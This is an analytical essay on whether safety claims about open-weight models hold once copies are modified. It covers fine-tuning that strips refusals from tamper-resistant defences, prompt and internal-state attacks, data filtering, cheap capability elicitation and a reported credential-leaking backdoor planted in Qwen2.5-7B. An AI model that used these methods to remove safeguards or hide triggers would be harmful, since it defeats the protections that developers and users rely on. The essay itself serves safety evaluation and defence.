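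Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, in a 2025 ICLR paper. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), changing the random seed, the training software or the fine-tuning data was enough to overturn the original conclusions. Such reversals seem to be common. *TamperBench* cites an earlier review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred.

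The developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker then decides how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and found that each assumes a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains only briefly. Some defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and others to make it lose its general abilities if it does. Neither outcome is guaranteed once the attacker exceeds the assumed limits.

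They then tested six of the defences on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. In each run, they fine-tuned the model for three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. Every model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a reply meets a harmful request. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

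Some of the defences were stronger than others. One, VAA, kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the model became harmful only as it lost general ability. An attacker gains little from a model that agrees to harmful requests but can no longer carry them out. *TamperBench* allows for this by counting an attack only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning falls by no more than 10 per cent. It tried nine attacks on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, with 40 settings for each pairing. Every model, including five with published defences, had at least one version that scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT.

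An attacker may not need to train the model at all. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested three models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard. Manipulating prompts or internal states made them give many more harmful replies without any further training. A robust claim about refusals therefore has to cover these attacks as well as fine-tuning.

Most of these evaluations measure whether a model refuses. They are strong evidence that refusals don't survive fine-tuning, but they don't establish whether gaps in a model's knowledge would last longer.

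### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed test of that question in language models. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens were web text, and the last 50 billion, used in an annealing stage, included more instructional and specialist material. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions of it.

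The full filter has two stages:

1. A keyword search looks for terms that another model had extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in. This clears about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents without further review.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and removes those it judges to contain the unwanted knowledge.

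The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. In the main pretraining stage, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the total. In the annealing stage, their strong filter did the same and removed 9.4 per cent of documents, while their weak filter used the classifier and removed 5 per cent. The filtering must also have removed a lot of harmless biology, but the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

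Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computing used in training, but filtering took a larger share of hardware time. The whole filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours. That is nearly a fifth of the roughly 16,000 H100-hours needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens at 40 per cent of peak speed. Filtering would still cost less than $6,000 at the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, and the developer can use the filtered data for more than one model.

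The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, which the Safety Gap Toolkit also uses. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. To reduce such shortcuts, they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options together and is scored on how probable it finds each one. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version.

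The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for two passes through the WMDP biology documents, a total of 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. Two runs updated every weight and two used LoRA. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, even though this was more than ten times the training needed to overcome the best suppression methods.

As well as filtering the training data, the researchers tried adding false information about biological threats to it. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that text that merely resembled biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

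### What resistance to 300 million tokens is worth

The experiment supports a ceiling against an attacker who trains the model on 300 million more tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion the developer used. It doesn't show what would happen if the attacker added 1 per cent, or 5.5 billion tokens.

The computing is also cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one full attack of this kind takes about 10 hours on an H200, a newer chip than the H100, and costs about $50. They treat the 305 million tokens as the amount of training needed to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues describe resistance up to that point. If the resistance did last that long, overcoming it would take more training, but even ten times as much would cost only about $500. In its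 tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with perhaps a million dollars or more, enough for 20,000 of the $50 runs.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands. They expect data to be the scarce resource. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that collecting good fine-tuning material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. Truly hazardous material might be even harder to collect.

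This makes the ceiling considerably more useful. At $50,000, the data would cost a thousand times as much as the computing, and an attacker without biological expertise may not be able to tell good data from bad. But the protection lasts only until someone publishes a suitable dataset, when the attacker's cost falls to the price of the computing alone. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore state both parts of the budget B: the amount of training it tested and the data it assumes attackers can't get.

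A claim that a model never learned an ability should also state how thoroughly researchers tried to recover it. Four runs on one set of documents are a narrow search, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks might recover more. Their unfiltered model was also weak, since they trained it only until it passed 50 per cent on the public WMDP biology test. The filter therefore kept out a fairly small amount of knowledge, of a kind that multiple-choice questions can measure. The study didn't test whether the filter would also keep a much stronger model from learning to plan an experiment or troubleshoot a failed one.

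### Knowledge supplied from outside

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if the user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each one with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so filtering had removed their knowledge of the subject but not their ability to read about it.

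Circuit breaking helped models with both defences resist answering even when the prompt contained the answer, and the combination also held up better against several other attacks. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text. This would be expected if circuit breaking only suppresses an ability, because fine-tuning would remove the suppression and the text would supply the missing fact.

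O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right document can read it without a model, so the model adds little. That is fair when the answer is in one abstract, but less convincing when the task requires combining fifty papers and spotting which ones disagree, because a capable model could save a novice a great deal of work. They also assume that the user knows what to look for. A developer who filters its training data therefore has to measure the model's maximum ability with search tools and documents available, as OpenAI did when it gave its biology version of gpt-oss a browser.

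### Evidence from other language models

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them, which keeps more of the surrounding text. They measured the effect by estimating how much compute a model trained on unfiltered data would need to reach the same level on medical text. For their largest model, token removal brought this below a 7,000th of the compute they had actually used, and document removal brought it to about a 30th. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The token-filtered models had little usable medical knowledge, and one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

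Fine-tuning narrowed these differences. Restoring the 1.8-billion-parameter model to the unfiltered level took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, yet found more than a tenfold advantage over suppression. The studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Rathi and Radford measured how well models predict medical text in general, a much wider field than biological threats, and their main document filter balanced the risk of removing harmless documents against the risk of missing relevant ones, instead of removing anything doubtful. Still, a developer can't assume the tenfold advantage will hold for its own model.

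The gpt-oss results raise a further doubt. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of that model's training data, yet the worst-case version still beat the expert mark on questions about the stages of making a biological threat. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The filter may have left a lot behind. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers, OpenAI among them, mention filtering without giving precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.
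- The model may have pieced the knowledge together from what remained. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from scraps of it in English documents.
- The biology training and the browser may have put back what the filter took out.

The worst-case version also did about as well as o4-mini, but that comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI reused filters from the earlier GPT-4o, so it may have filtered o4-mini's data too. Still, the high score on the threat questions shows that a developer can't assume a model's maximum ability is low because its training data was filtered. The developer has to either train an unfiltered version for comparison, which is expensive for a large model, or test the filtered model as thoroughly as an unfiltered one.

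### Biological models

Some models learn from protein or genome sequences instead of human language. Their developers often publish the weights and have made data exclusion their main safeguard. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that leaving out viral proteins noticeably reduced the performance of ESM3, a protein model, on virus-related tests. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, and the model did poorly on related tasks. But viral sequences are widely available in public databases, so the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues rely on is mostly absent here.

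Maiwald and colleagues ran the most controlled experiment. They trained versions of ESM-2, another protein model, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some on data without viral proteins. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect, and each ranking was scored from 0 for no agreement with laboratory results to 1 for perfect agreement. Filtering lowered the largest model's average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left its score on other proteins nearly unchanged. As with Rathi and Radford's models, filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

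Most of the average loss came from the retrovirus family. In the family that includes influenza, the score fell by only 0.018. A developer who reported the average as a reduction in dangerous ability would have been wrong about influenza, even before anyone changed the weights.

Fine-tuning on the excluded sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. The most expensive case was restoring the largest model's ability to predict missing parts of viral proteins. It took 12 to 20 H100-hours, about 0.25 to 0.4 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, and cost at most $79 at $4 an hour. The same share of training in *Deep Ignorance* would be 1.4 to 2.3 billion tokens, five to eight times as many as O'Brien and colleagues tried. Protein models are too different from language models for this to be a prediction, but it suggests that a test that stops at 0.05 per cent of the original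 training may be too short.

The results for Evo 2 are more mixed. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned its 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. They then tested whether it could identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19, which was in none of its training data, to escape immunity. The model's score rose to 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. This is only partial recovery, and an existing specialised tool does better, scoring 0.8. The fine-tuned model also predicted unseen viral genomes slightly better than a control version trained on viruses that infect bacteria, but with only 12 test genomes the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers had to shorten the sequences the model read at once, which may have held it back.

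*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that how much ability fine-tuning recovers depends on how closely the new data resembles the target. After less than one H100-hour of fine-tuning on data that included a species' close relatives but not the species itself, Evo 2 predicted that species' sequences about as well as harmless sequences from its original training data. When the researchers left out a whole genus, the grouping above species, longer fine-tuning helped much less in one case and made no significant difference in the other.

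Fine-tuning for 28.9 H100-hours also raised the correlation between Evo 2's predicted mutation effects and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164. The readout of the model's internal states described earlier reached 0.159 on a similar test without fine-tuning, so the model had apparently learned something relevant from other organisms. Excluding data is therefore some evidence that an ability is absent, but a developer still has to check. All these correlations are weak, and the researchers don't think the model is readily exploitable for harm at present.

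GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that data filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them. For biological models with public data, the measured delay is a few hours to about a day of training on one chip, plus the time and skill needed to prepare the training. That delay can still matter against a novice, but it's weak support for a claimed limit on the model's capabilities that is meant to hold even for a professional laboratory.

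### Harms that need only willingness

Data filtering can work only if the harm depends on knowledge that a developer can leave out. Threatening letters and insults don't depend on such knowledge, because a model that writes good letters and understands insults can produce both. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that others had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. In earlier studies, such filtering sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack with prompts.

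O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a model trained without them lacks that knowledge. Toxicity and willingness to help with harmful requests are propensities that don't require precise knowledge, and a model can acquire them from almost any text. It may even need examples of abuse to recognise what it should refuse.

Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment fits this account. They taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions, and the token-filtered ones learned this better than the unfiltered model. They think this is because the models only had to distinguish words they had seen in training from words they hadn't. That wouldn't work for toxic text, which mostly uses ordinary words in an unpleasant way.

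| Harm | What a model needs | Can the developer leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Threats, hate speech and harassment | Ordinary language and willingness | No |
| Fraudulent messages | Persuasive writing and willingness | No, because honest letters need the same skill |
| Help with a biological weapon | Specialist facts and practical laboratory knowledge | Partly, if the facts are rare and the filter finds them |
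| Breaking into computer systems | Programming, knowledge of software flaws and persistence on long tasks | Only a small part, because most of it is useful for ordinary software work |

This division is rough, since a fraud may need inside knowledge of a bank and some dangerous biology is in standard textbooks. Cyberattacks are the hardest case for a developer because gpt-oss lacked the ability to manage long tasks, which customers want as much as attackers do. Even if a developer filtered reports of known software flaws from the training data, each improvement in the model's general ability to write and test code could still make it better at hacking.

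## What can raise a capability ceiling after release

Filtering training data limits abilities that depend on particular facts. Reasoning depends on them much less. In early 2025, two research teams each made an open model much better at mathematics with about a thousand examples, and one team spent about $14 on computing. These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that adding capability costs far more than removing refusals.

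### A thousand worked examples

For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions, about half of them from one large set of mathematics problems, and had a Google model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They dropped badly formatted examples and questions that either of two Qwen models could already answer. From the rest they chose 1,000 examples across 50 fields, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, on these examples took 26 minutes with 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. At the rental price of $2 an hour assumed earlier, that is about $14. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars.

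The main test was AIME 2024, 30 hard problems from an American school competition. The model's score rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, or from 8 correct answers to 15. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, it rose from 49.0 to 56.6 per cent.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples. Its AIME score rose from 16.5 to 57.1, and its score on 500 other competition problems rose from 79.4 to 94.8. The two teams' starting AIME scores differ by ten points for the same model and problems. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, while the *s1* team used one attempt, in which the model always chose its most probable next word. The test has only 30 problems, so a gap of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

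Researchers have specialised models for medicine with similarly little compute. According to *m1* (2025), training a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about medical questions took minutes on eight H100s, and a 32-billion-parameter model took a few hours on 16.

Choosing the examples takes more effort than running the training. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems, used several models to find the hard ones, and examined the solutions together. Careless selection is much less effective. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples picked at random from their pool, it scored only 36.7 on AIME. In the *LIMO* tests, training on 100,000 examples from a public mathematics dataset lowered the score from 16.5 to 6.5. But both teams published their data, so anyone who repeats the training pays only for the computing.

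### Whether the examples taught anything

Both teams believe the model could already reason and that the examples only brought the ability out. Several of their results support this.

An automated grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the answers in the *s1* examples correct. Examples with wrong answers teach mathematics poorly, but they can still show a model how to work at length and check itself. Training on all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 took 394 chip-hours and raised the AIME score only from 50.0 to 53.3, a difference well within the margin of error. The larger set should have helped more if the examples had been supplying missing knowledge.

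The *LIMO* examples contained no problems in Chinese, yet the model's score on a Chinese school mathematics competition rose from 27.3 to 75.4. Ye and colleagues also trained an older Qwen model of the same size and design on the same examples. It scored only 10.0 on AIME, against 57.1 for the newer model, which was pretrained on more and better mathematics. The newer model's pretraining data may also have included problems close to those in the tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

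The examples therefore seem to have elicited an existing ability, and the difference in cost between eliciting and teaching still holds. But this doesn't help a developer who has already published a ceiling. Anyone who tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by prompting it when it was released in September 2024 would have found that it solved about 8 of the 30 problems. By the end of January 2025, $14 of computing could nearly double that score. The tester would have had little reason to expect this, because OpenAI released o1, the first well-known model trained to reason at length, in the same month as Qwen2.5.

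### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The *s1* examples are a small case, since a Google model generated them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a much larger case. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used its reasoning model R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models on them. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9 on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's score.

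To test whether a model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone. The run used more than five million attempts (over 10,000 steps of 512 each). The resulting model scored 47.0, compared with 72.6 for the model that learned from R1.

Other developers soon improved the distilled models with reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had not used on them and had explicitly left to the research community. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 55.5 to 69.8 and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 72.6 to 79.7, about level with R1. The table shows how much developers improved Qwen2.5-32B in about eight months.

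| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Added training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's instruction-tuned version | None | 26.7 or 16.5, depending on the test method |
| *s1* | 1,000 examples | 50.0 |
| *LIMO* | 817 examples | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek, reinforcement learning alone | Over 10,000 steps | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek, distilled from R1 | 800,000 examples | 72.6 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | The distilled version plus reinforcement learning | 79.7 |

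The last three started from Alibaba's pretrained model, not its instruction-tuned version, so the first row is only a rough baseline for them.

Distillation on this scale probably taught the model something new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the distilled 7-billion-parameter model with the Qwen model it came from. The distilled model solved more problems at every number of attempts they tested. If R1's examples had only made it produce Qwen's existing solutions more often, the original should have caught up when given enough attempts.

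Training on 800,000 examples was still fairly cheap. If training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, the *s1* figures imply about 5,300 chip-hours, or $11,000. The dataset can also be much smaller. The distillation set in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) consists of R1's answers, both right and wrong, to 920 old AIME problems.

A student's ceiling therefore depends on which teachers are available. R1 did not exist when Alibaba released Qwen2.5, so no test at the time could have used it as a teacher. Each stronger model that people can download may raise the ceilings of older ones, even if training methods stay the same. In a sensitive field, the teacher must also answer questions rather than refuse them, which a strong open model will do once someone has removed its refusals.

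### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it has. They usually test this by measuring pass@1, the average share of problems a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of eight of them and no chance with the other two. After training, it solves five problems 80 per cent of the time and never solves the rest. The scores are then:

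| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 40% |
| 100 | 79.5% | 50% |

Training made the model ten times as reliable but reduced the number of problems it can solve at all. Given about 20 or more attempts, the original model does better.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more problems before reinforcement learning than after it, with 128 attempts at each. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 during training, while pass@256 fell. To check whether the original model's correct answers were lucky guesses, the researchers read its solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of those problems, at least one solution used sound reasoning throughout.

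Later studies of other models found similar results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 attempts at each.

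The main reply is that these training runs were too short or the models too small. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in *ProRL* that more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning let a 1.5-billion-parameter model solve some problems that its starting version never solved, however many attempts it was given. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found that sustained training brought a modest real gain in reasoning, along with a much larger gain from better formatting. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and describe a "discovery" phase, in which the range of problems it could solve grew, followed by a "sharpening" phase, in which it became more reliable within that range. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result.

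*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, suggests how both sides could be right. Reinforcement learning makes a model succeed more often on problems it already solves sometimes, and may teach it something new on problems near the limit of its ability. On problems far beyond that limit, the model produces no successes to reward. *DiffCoT* (2026) describes two 8-billion-parameter models that solved no AIME problems, so the researchers could not train them on their own successes. DeepSeek likewise got no useful improvement on AIME from its early 7- and 16-billion-parameter models, and moved to larger ones.

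In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still described the question as debated. I expect much of the disagreement to remain, because researchers can only show that a model failed to solve a problem in the attempts they made. Tang and colleagues themselves describe discovery as unlocking "dormant pathways", which sounds more like eliciting an ability than teaching one.

### Why reliability alone can matter

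Whether training adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable may matter less for a safety claim than it seems. A person who can check answers easily, such as a programmer with automatic tests, can ask a model a hundred times and keep the attempt that works, so the relevant score is pass@100, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds. Someone repairing a boiler from a model's instructions can't tell a good answer from a bad one in advance and bears the consequences of every mistake, so pass@1 matters more. Novices are usually in the same position. Training that only raises pass@1 from 4 to 40 per cent can make a model useful to them, even if an expert could already have got the same answers from it.

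Reliability also compounds over long tasks. A model that gets each of ten steps right 70 per cent of the time finishes the whole task 3 per cent of the time. If fine-tuning raises its success rate to 95 per cent per step, it finishes 60 per cent of the time, even though it hasn't learned any new steps.

A developer can anticipate some of these gains by testing with many attempts, as OpenAI did when it allowed gpt-oss 12 attempts at each hacking challenge. If reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes common, the original model's pass@k indicates how far pass@1 could rise. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning methods and found that each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256, so a better method could still bring large gains. Pass@k does not indicate how much distillation could improve the model.

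### Gains that leave the weights alone

People can also improve a model's performance without training it. Muennighoff and colleagues made their model reason for longer. Whenever it was about to stop, they prevented it and added "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work. This raised its AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7. The gain levelled off after about six repetitions, and too many made the model repeat itself in loops.

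Another method is to collect many answers and take the most common one. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that doing this with 64 answers per problem raised R1's AIME score from 79.8 to 86.7. R1 solved 90.0 per cent of the problems at least once in 64 attempts, so voting captured about two-thirds of the possible gain without anyone having to recognise a correct answer. GPT-4o gained less, rising from 9.3 to 13.4. Voting works best when answers are short and easy to compare, such as numbers, and is harder to use with long plans.

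Tools, retrieved documents and scaffolds can also raise a model's capability ceiling. The browser in OpenAI's biology tests and the abstracts given to filtered models both did so. A scaffold is software that runs a model through a task, for example by splitting it into steps and feeding back the results. Better scaffolds and search tools will keep appearing after a model's release, and they work with weights that people have already downloaded.

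In 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common measure for such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their compute-equivalent gain is

CEG = C′ / C,

where C is the computing used to train the original model, and C′ is the computing needed to train a model that does as well without the improvement. If a model with a browser matches one trained with five times the computing, the browser's gain is 5. They estimated gains from published results for tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and specially generated training data. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computing, and some more than a twentyfold one. Where fine-tuning was needed, it typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training.

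The 2025 results took very different amounts of computing. Training *s1* used about 0.0003 per cent of the computing for Qwen2.5-32B's pretraining, assuming 18 trillion tokens and the chip speed used earlier. R1's reasoning training used much more. DeepSeek puts it at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, which is still well within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss.

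The gains from this training varied by task. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 on AIME, while DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, scored 39.2. On GPQA, which requires more scientific knowledge, the small model scored 49.1 and V3 scored 59.1. R1 itself scored twice as high as V3 on AIME but only slightly higher on a test of obscure facts (30.1 against 24.9). Cheap training in reasoning is therefore more likely to raise a ceiling set by poor planning or calculation than one set by missing facts.

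The same training would also be cheap on the largest open models of 2026. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, about a third more than Qwen2.5-32B, so training it on the *s1* examples should take about nine chip-hours of arithmetic. Memory is the larger obstacle. At 16 bits each, Muse Spark Open's 816 billion parameters fill 1.6 terabytes, so training even a small adapter would need at least 21 chips with 80 GB each. Even if using that many chips made the training ten times less efficient, it would cost only about $180.

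A current model would probably gain less from those examples, because its developer has already trained it to reason. In *What Broke & Why*, a model with such training gained 2.1 points, though the method and test differ from those in *s1*. The next improvement that takes little compute may well come from a technique nobody has tried yet, as Qwen2.5's came from long reasoning.

### How long a measured ceiling lasts

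These results add two conditions to C(B), the ceiling for modification budget B. It also depends on the aids people may use, A, and on the date, t, which determines what methods, data and teacher models exist. The claim that a model stays below a danger threshold K becomes

C(B, A, t) ≤ K.

Li and Liu argue that what a model can do in practice also depends on how people sample and judge its answers. A published ceiling should therefore state how many attempts the testers allowed, how much reasoning time the model had, which tools and documents it could use, and which stronger models supplied training data.

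For a fixed budget and list of aids, the ceiling can only stay the same or rise over time, because published methods and datasets rarely disappear. How long the claim holds depends on the margin between the measured score and the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a score of 60 on AIME 2024 were dangerous. A developer who tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by prompting alone would have measured 26.7 and reported a margin of 33 points. DeepSeek's distilled version passed 60 four months later. A developer who had first trained the model on a thousand good examples would have measured 50 to 57, a margin of only 3 to 10 points. Both would have started from the same weights, so much of the first margin came from weak testing.

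Qwen2.5-32B's score jumped when long reasoning and a strong teacher became available, rather than climbing at a steady rate. Its history therefore gives little support for dividing the margin by a yearly rate of improvement to estimate when it will run out. The margin also has to be larger than the measurement error, and two careful teams differed by ten points on that model's starting score. A developer can still set a date for testing the model again, and test it sooner if a new training method or a much stronger open model appears.

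Breaking an older model's ceiling often does less harm once stronger open models exist, because an attacker can use one of those instead. But an attacker may prefer a smaller model that runs on cheap hardware, and the distilled Qwen models show that distillation can give a small model much of a larger one's skill.

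## Which claims remain defensible after modification

A developer can defend a claim about open weights if modifying a copy can't make the claim false, or if the claim states how much modification it covers. The table sorts common claims by what would refute them. Its examples and figures are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would make it false | Scope to state | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
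| Behaviour of one identified, unaltered file | "The file with this signature refuses 99% of the requests in this test." | A fair repeat of the test on the same file with a clearly different result | The exact file, the requests, the settings and the marking rule | A signature and a test that others can repeat |
| How the developer made the model | "We removed documents on biological threats from the pretraining data." | Records showing that the filter didn't run, or missed what it was meant to remove | The training stage, what the filter looked for and how much it removed | Filter code, counts and an outside check of a sample |
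| Cost of removing a safeguard | "Removing the refusals costs at least $5,000." | Anyone doing it for less | The attacks tried, what counts as removal, and the date | Attempts by independent attackers |
| Ceiling within a budget | "Nobody with $200,000 can make a version that scores above 60% on this test." | One version, made within the budget, that scores higher | Domain, budget, aids, test and date | Worst-case fine-tuning, and reasons to trust the search |
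| Marginal claim | "This release adds at most 2 points to what open models already offer." | A stronger version of the new model, or a weaker baseline than the developer measured | The models in the baseline, the budget and the date | The same worst-case training for every model compared |
| Unqualified claim of safe behaviour | "The model will not help anyone build a weapon." | Any modified copy that helps | None, unless the developer turns it into one of the claims above | None would be enough |

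Within days of the release of most popular open models, people publish a version with refusals removed, which disproves the unqualified claim that the model refuses harmful requests. Often the fault is in the claim's wording, not the test behind it. "The model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests" may be true of the published file but false of the modified copies people run. A developer who doesn't specify the published file is making the claim about both.

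### Identifying the file before testing it

A claim about one file's behaviour is useful only to people who can tell that they have that file. A developer can help by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Signing the hash with a private key lets others confirm who published it. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* describes signing models so that customers can detect unauthorised changes before deployment.

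*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance for companies from Microsoft and NVIDIA on 16 October. The guidance, as Help Net Security quotes it, starts with the advice to "establish provenance before behavior", because "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A company that uses an unsigned model should record the model's integrity as an open risk.

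Backdoors show why the order matters. Help Net Security reports that the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside a coding tool and encountered its trigger, it disclosed the project's credentials. If such a trigger appeared in one test prompt in a billion, a company that tried 10,000 prompts would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, but comparing the file's hash with the original's would reveal the alteration immediately. In another study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by altering only about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters.

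A signature can't show that the original was sound. If someone poisoned the developer's training data, the signed file has the fault too. The signature also doesn't cover the compressed versions that many people download to run on smaller machines, because those are different files with different hashes. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that compression can weaken a model's protections without affecting its performance on tasks. A developer who wants a refusal rate to apply to those users has to test and sign the compressed files too.

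Customers who use an open model through a hosting company never see the model file. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that could address this by producing a cryptographic proof that a specific model generated a specific reply. On one H100 it handles about 110 tokens a second, so proofs for a million tokens would take about two and a half hours and cost $5 at the rental price assumed earlier. Per chip, that is about 72 times slower than running the same model normally. The prototype is too slow to check every reply but cheap enough for spot checks. Anthropic doesn't promise that the running code, the published paper and the formally verified protocol match exactly.

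Testing is worthwhile once a company knows which file it has. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for such tests, on 1 December 2026. A public index that scores models on both harmful and legitimate requests also draws on the risk categories that NVIDIA and Microsoft developed.

### What a fact about training supports

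Nobody can change what happened during a past training run. Developers usually report such facts because they want readers to draw conclusions from them, and the conclusions are less secure. Take the example of filtered data:

1. The developer removed documents on biological threats before pretraining.
2. The released model therefore lacks the knowledge in them.
3. Modified copies therefore can't help anyone make a biological weapon.

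If the first statement is true, it stays true whatever people do to the weights. The second can be false on the day of release because the filter may have missed too much, as the high biology scores of OpenAI's worst-case gpt-oss suggest. The third can be true at release but become false once someone trains a copy on the missing material. It can also fail without any training, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

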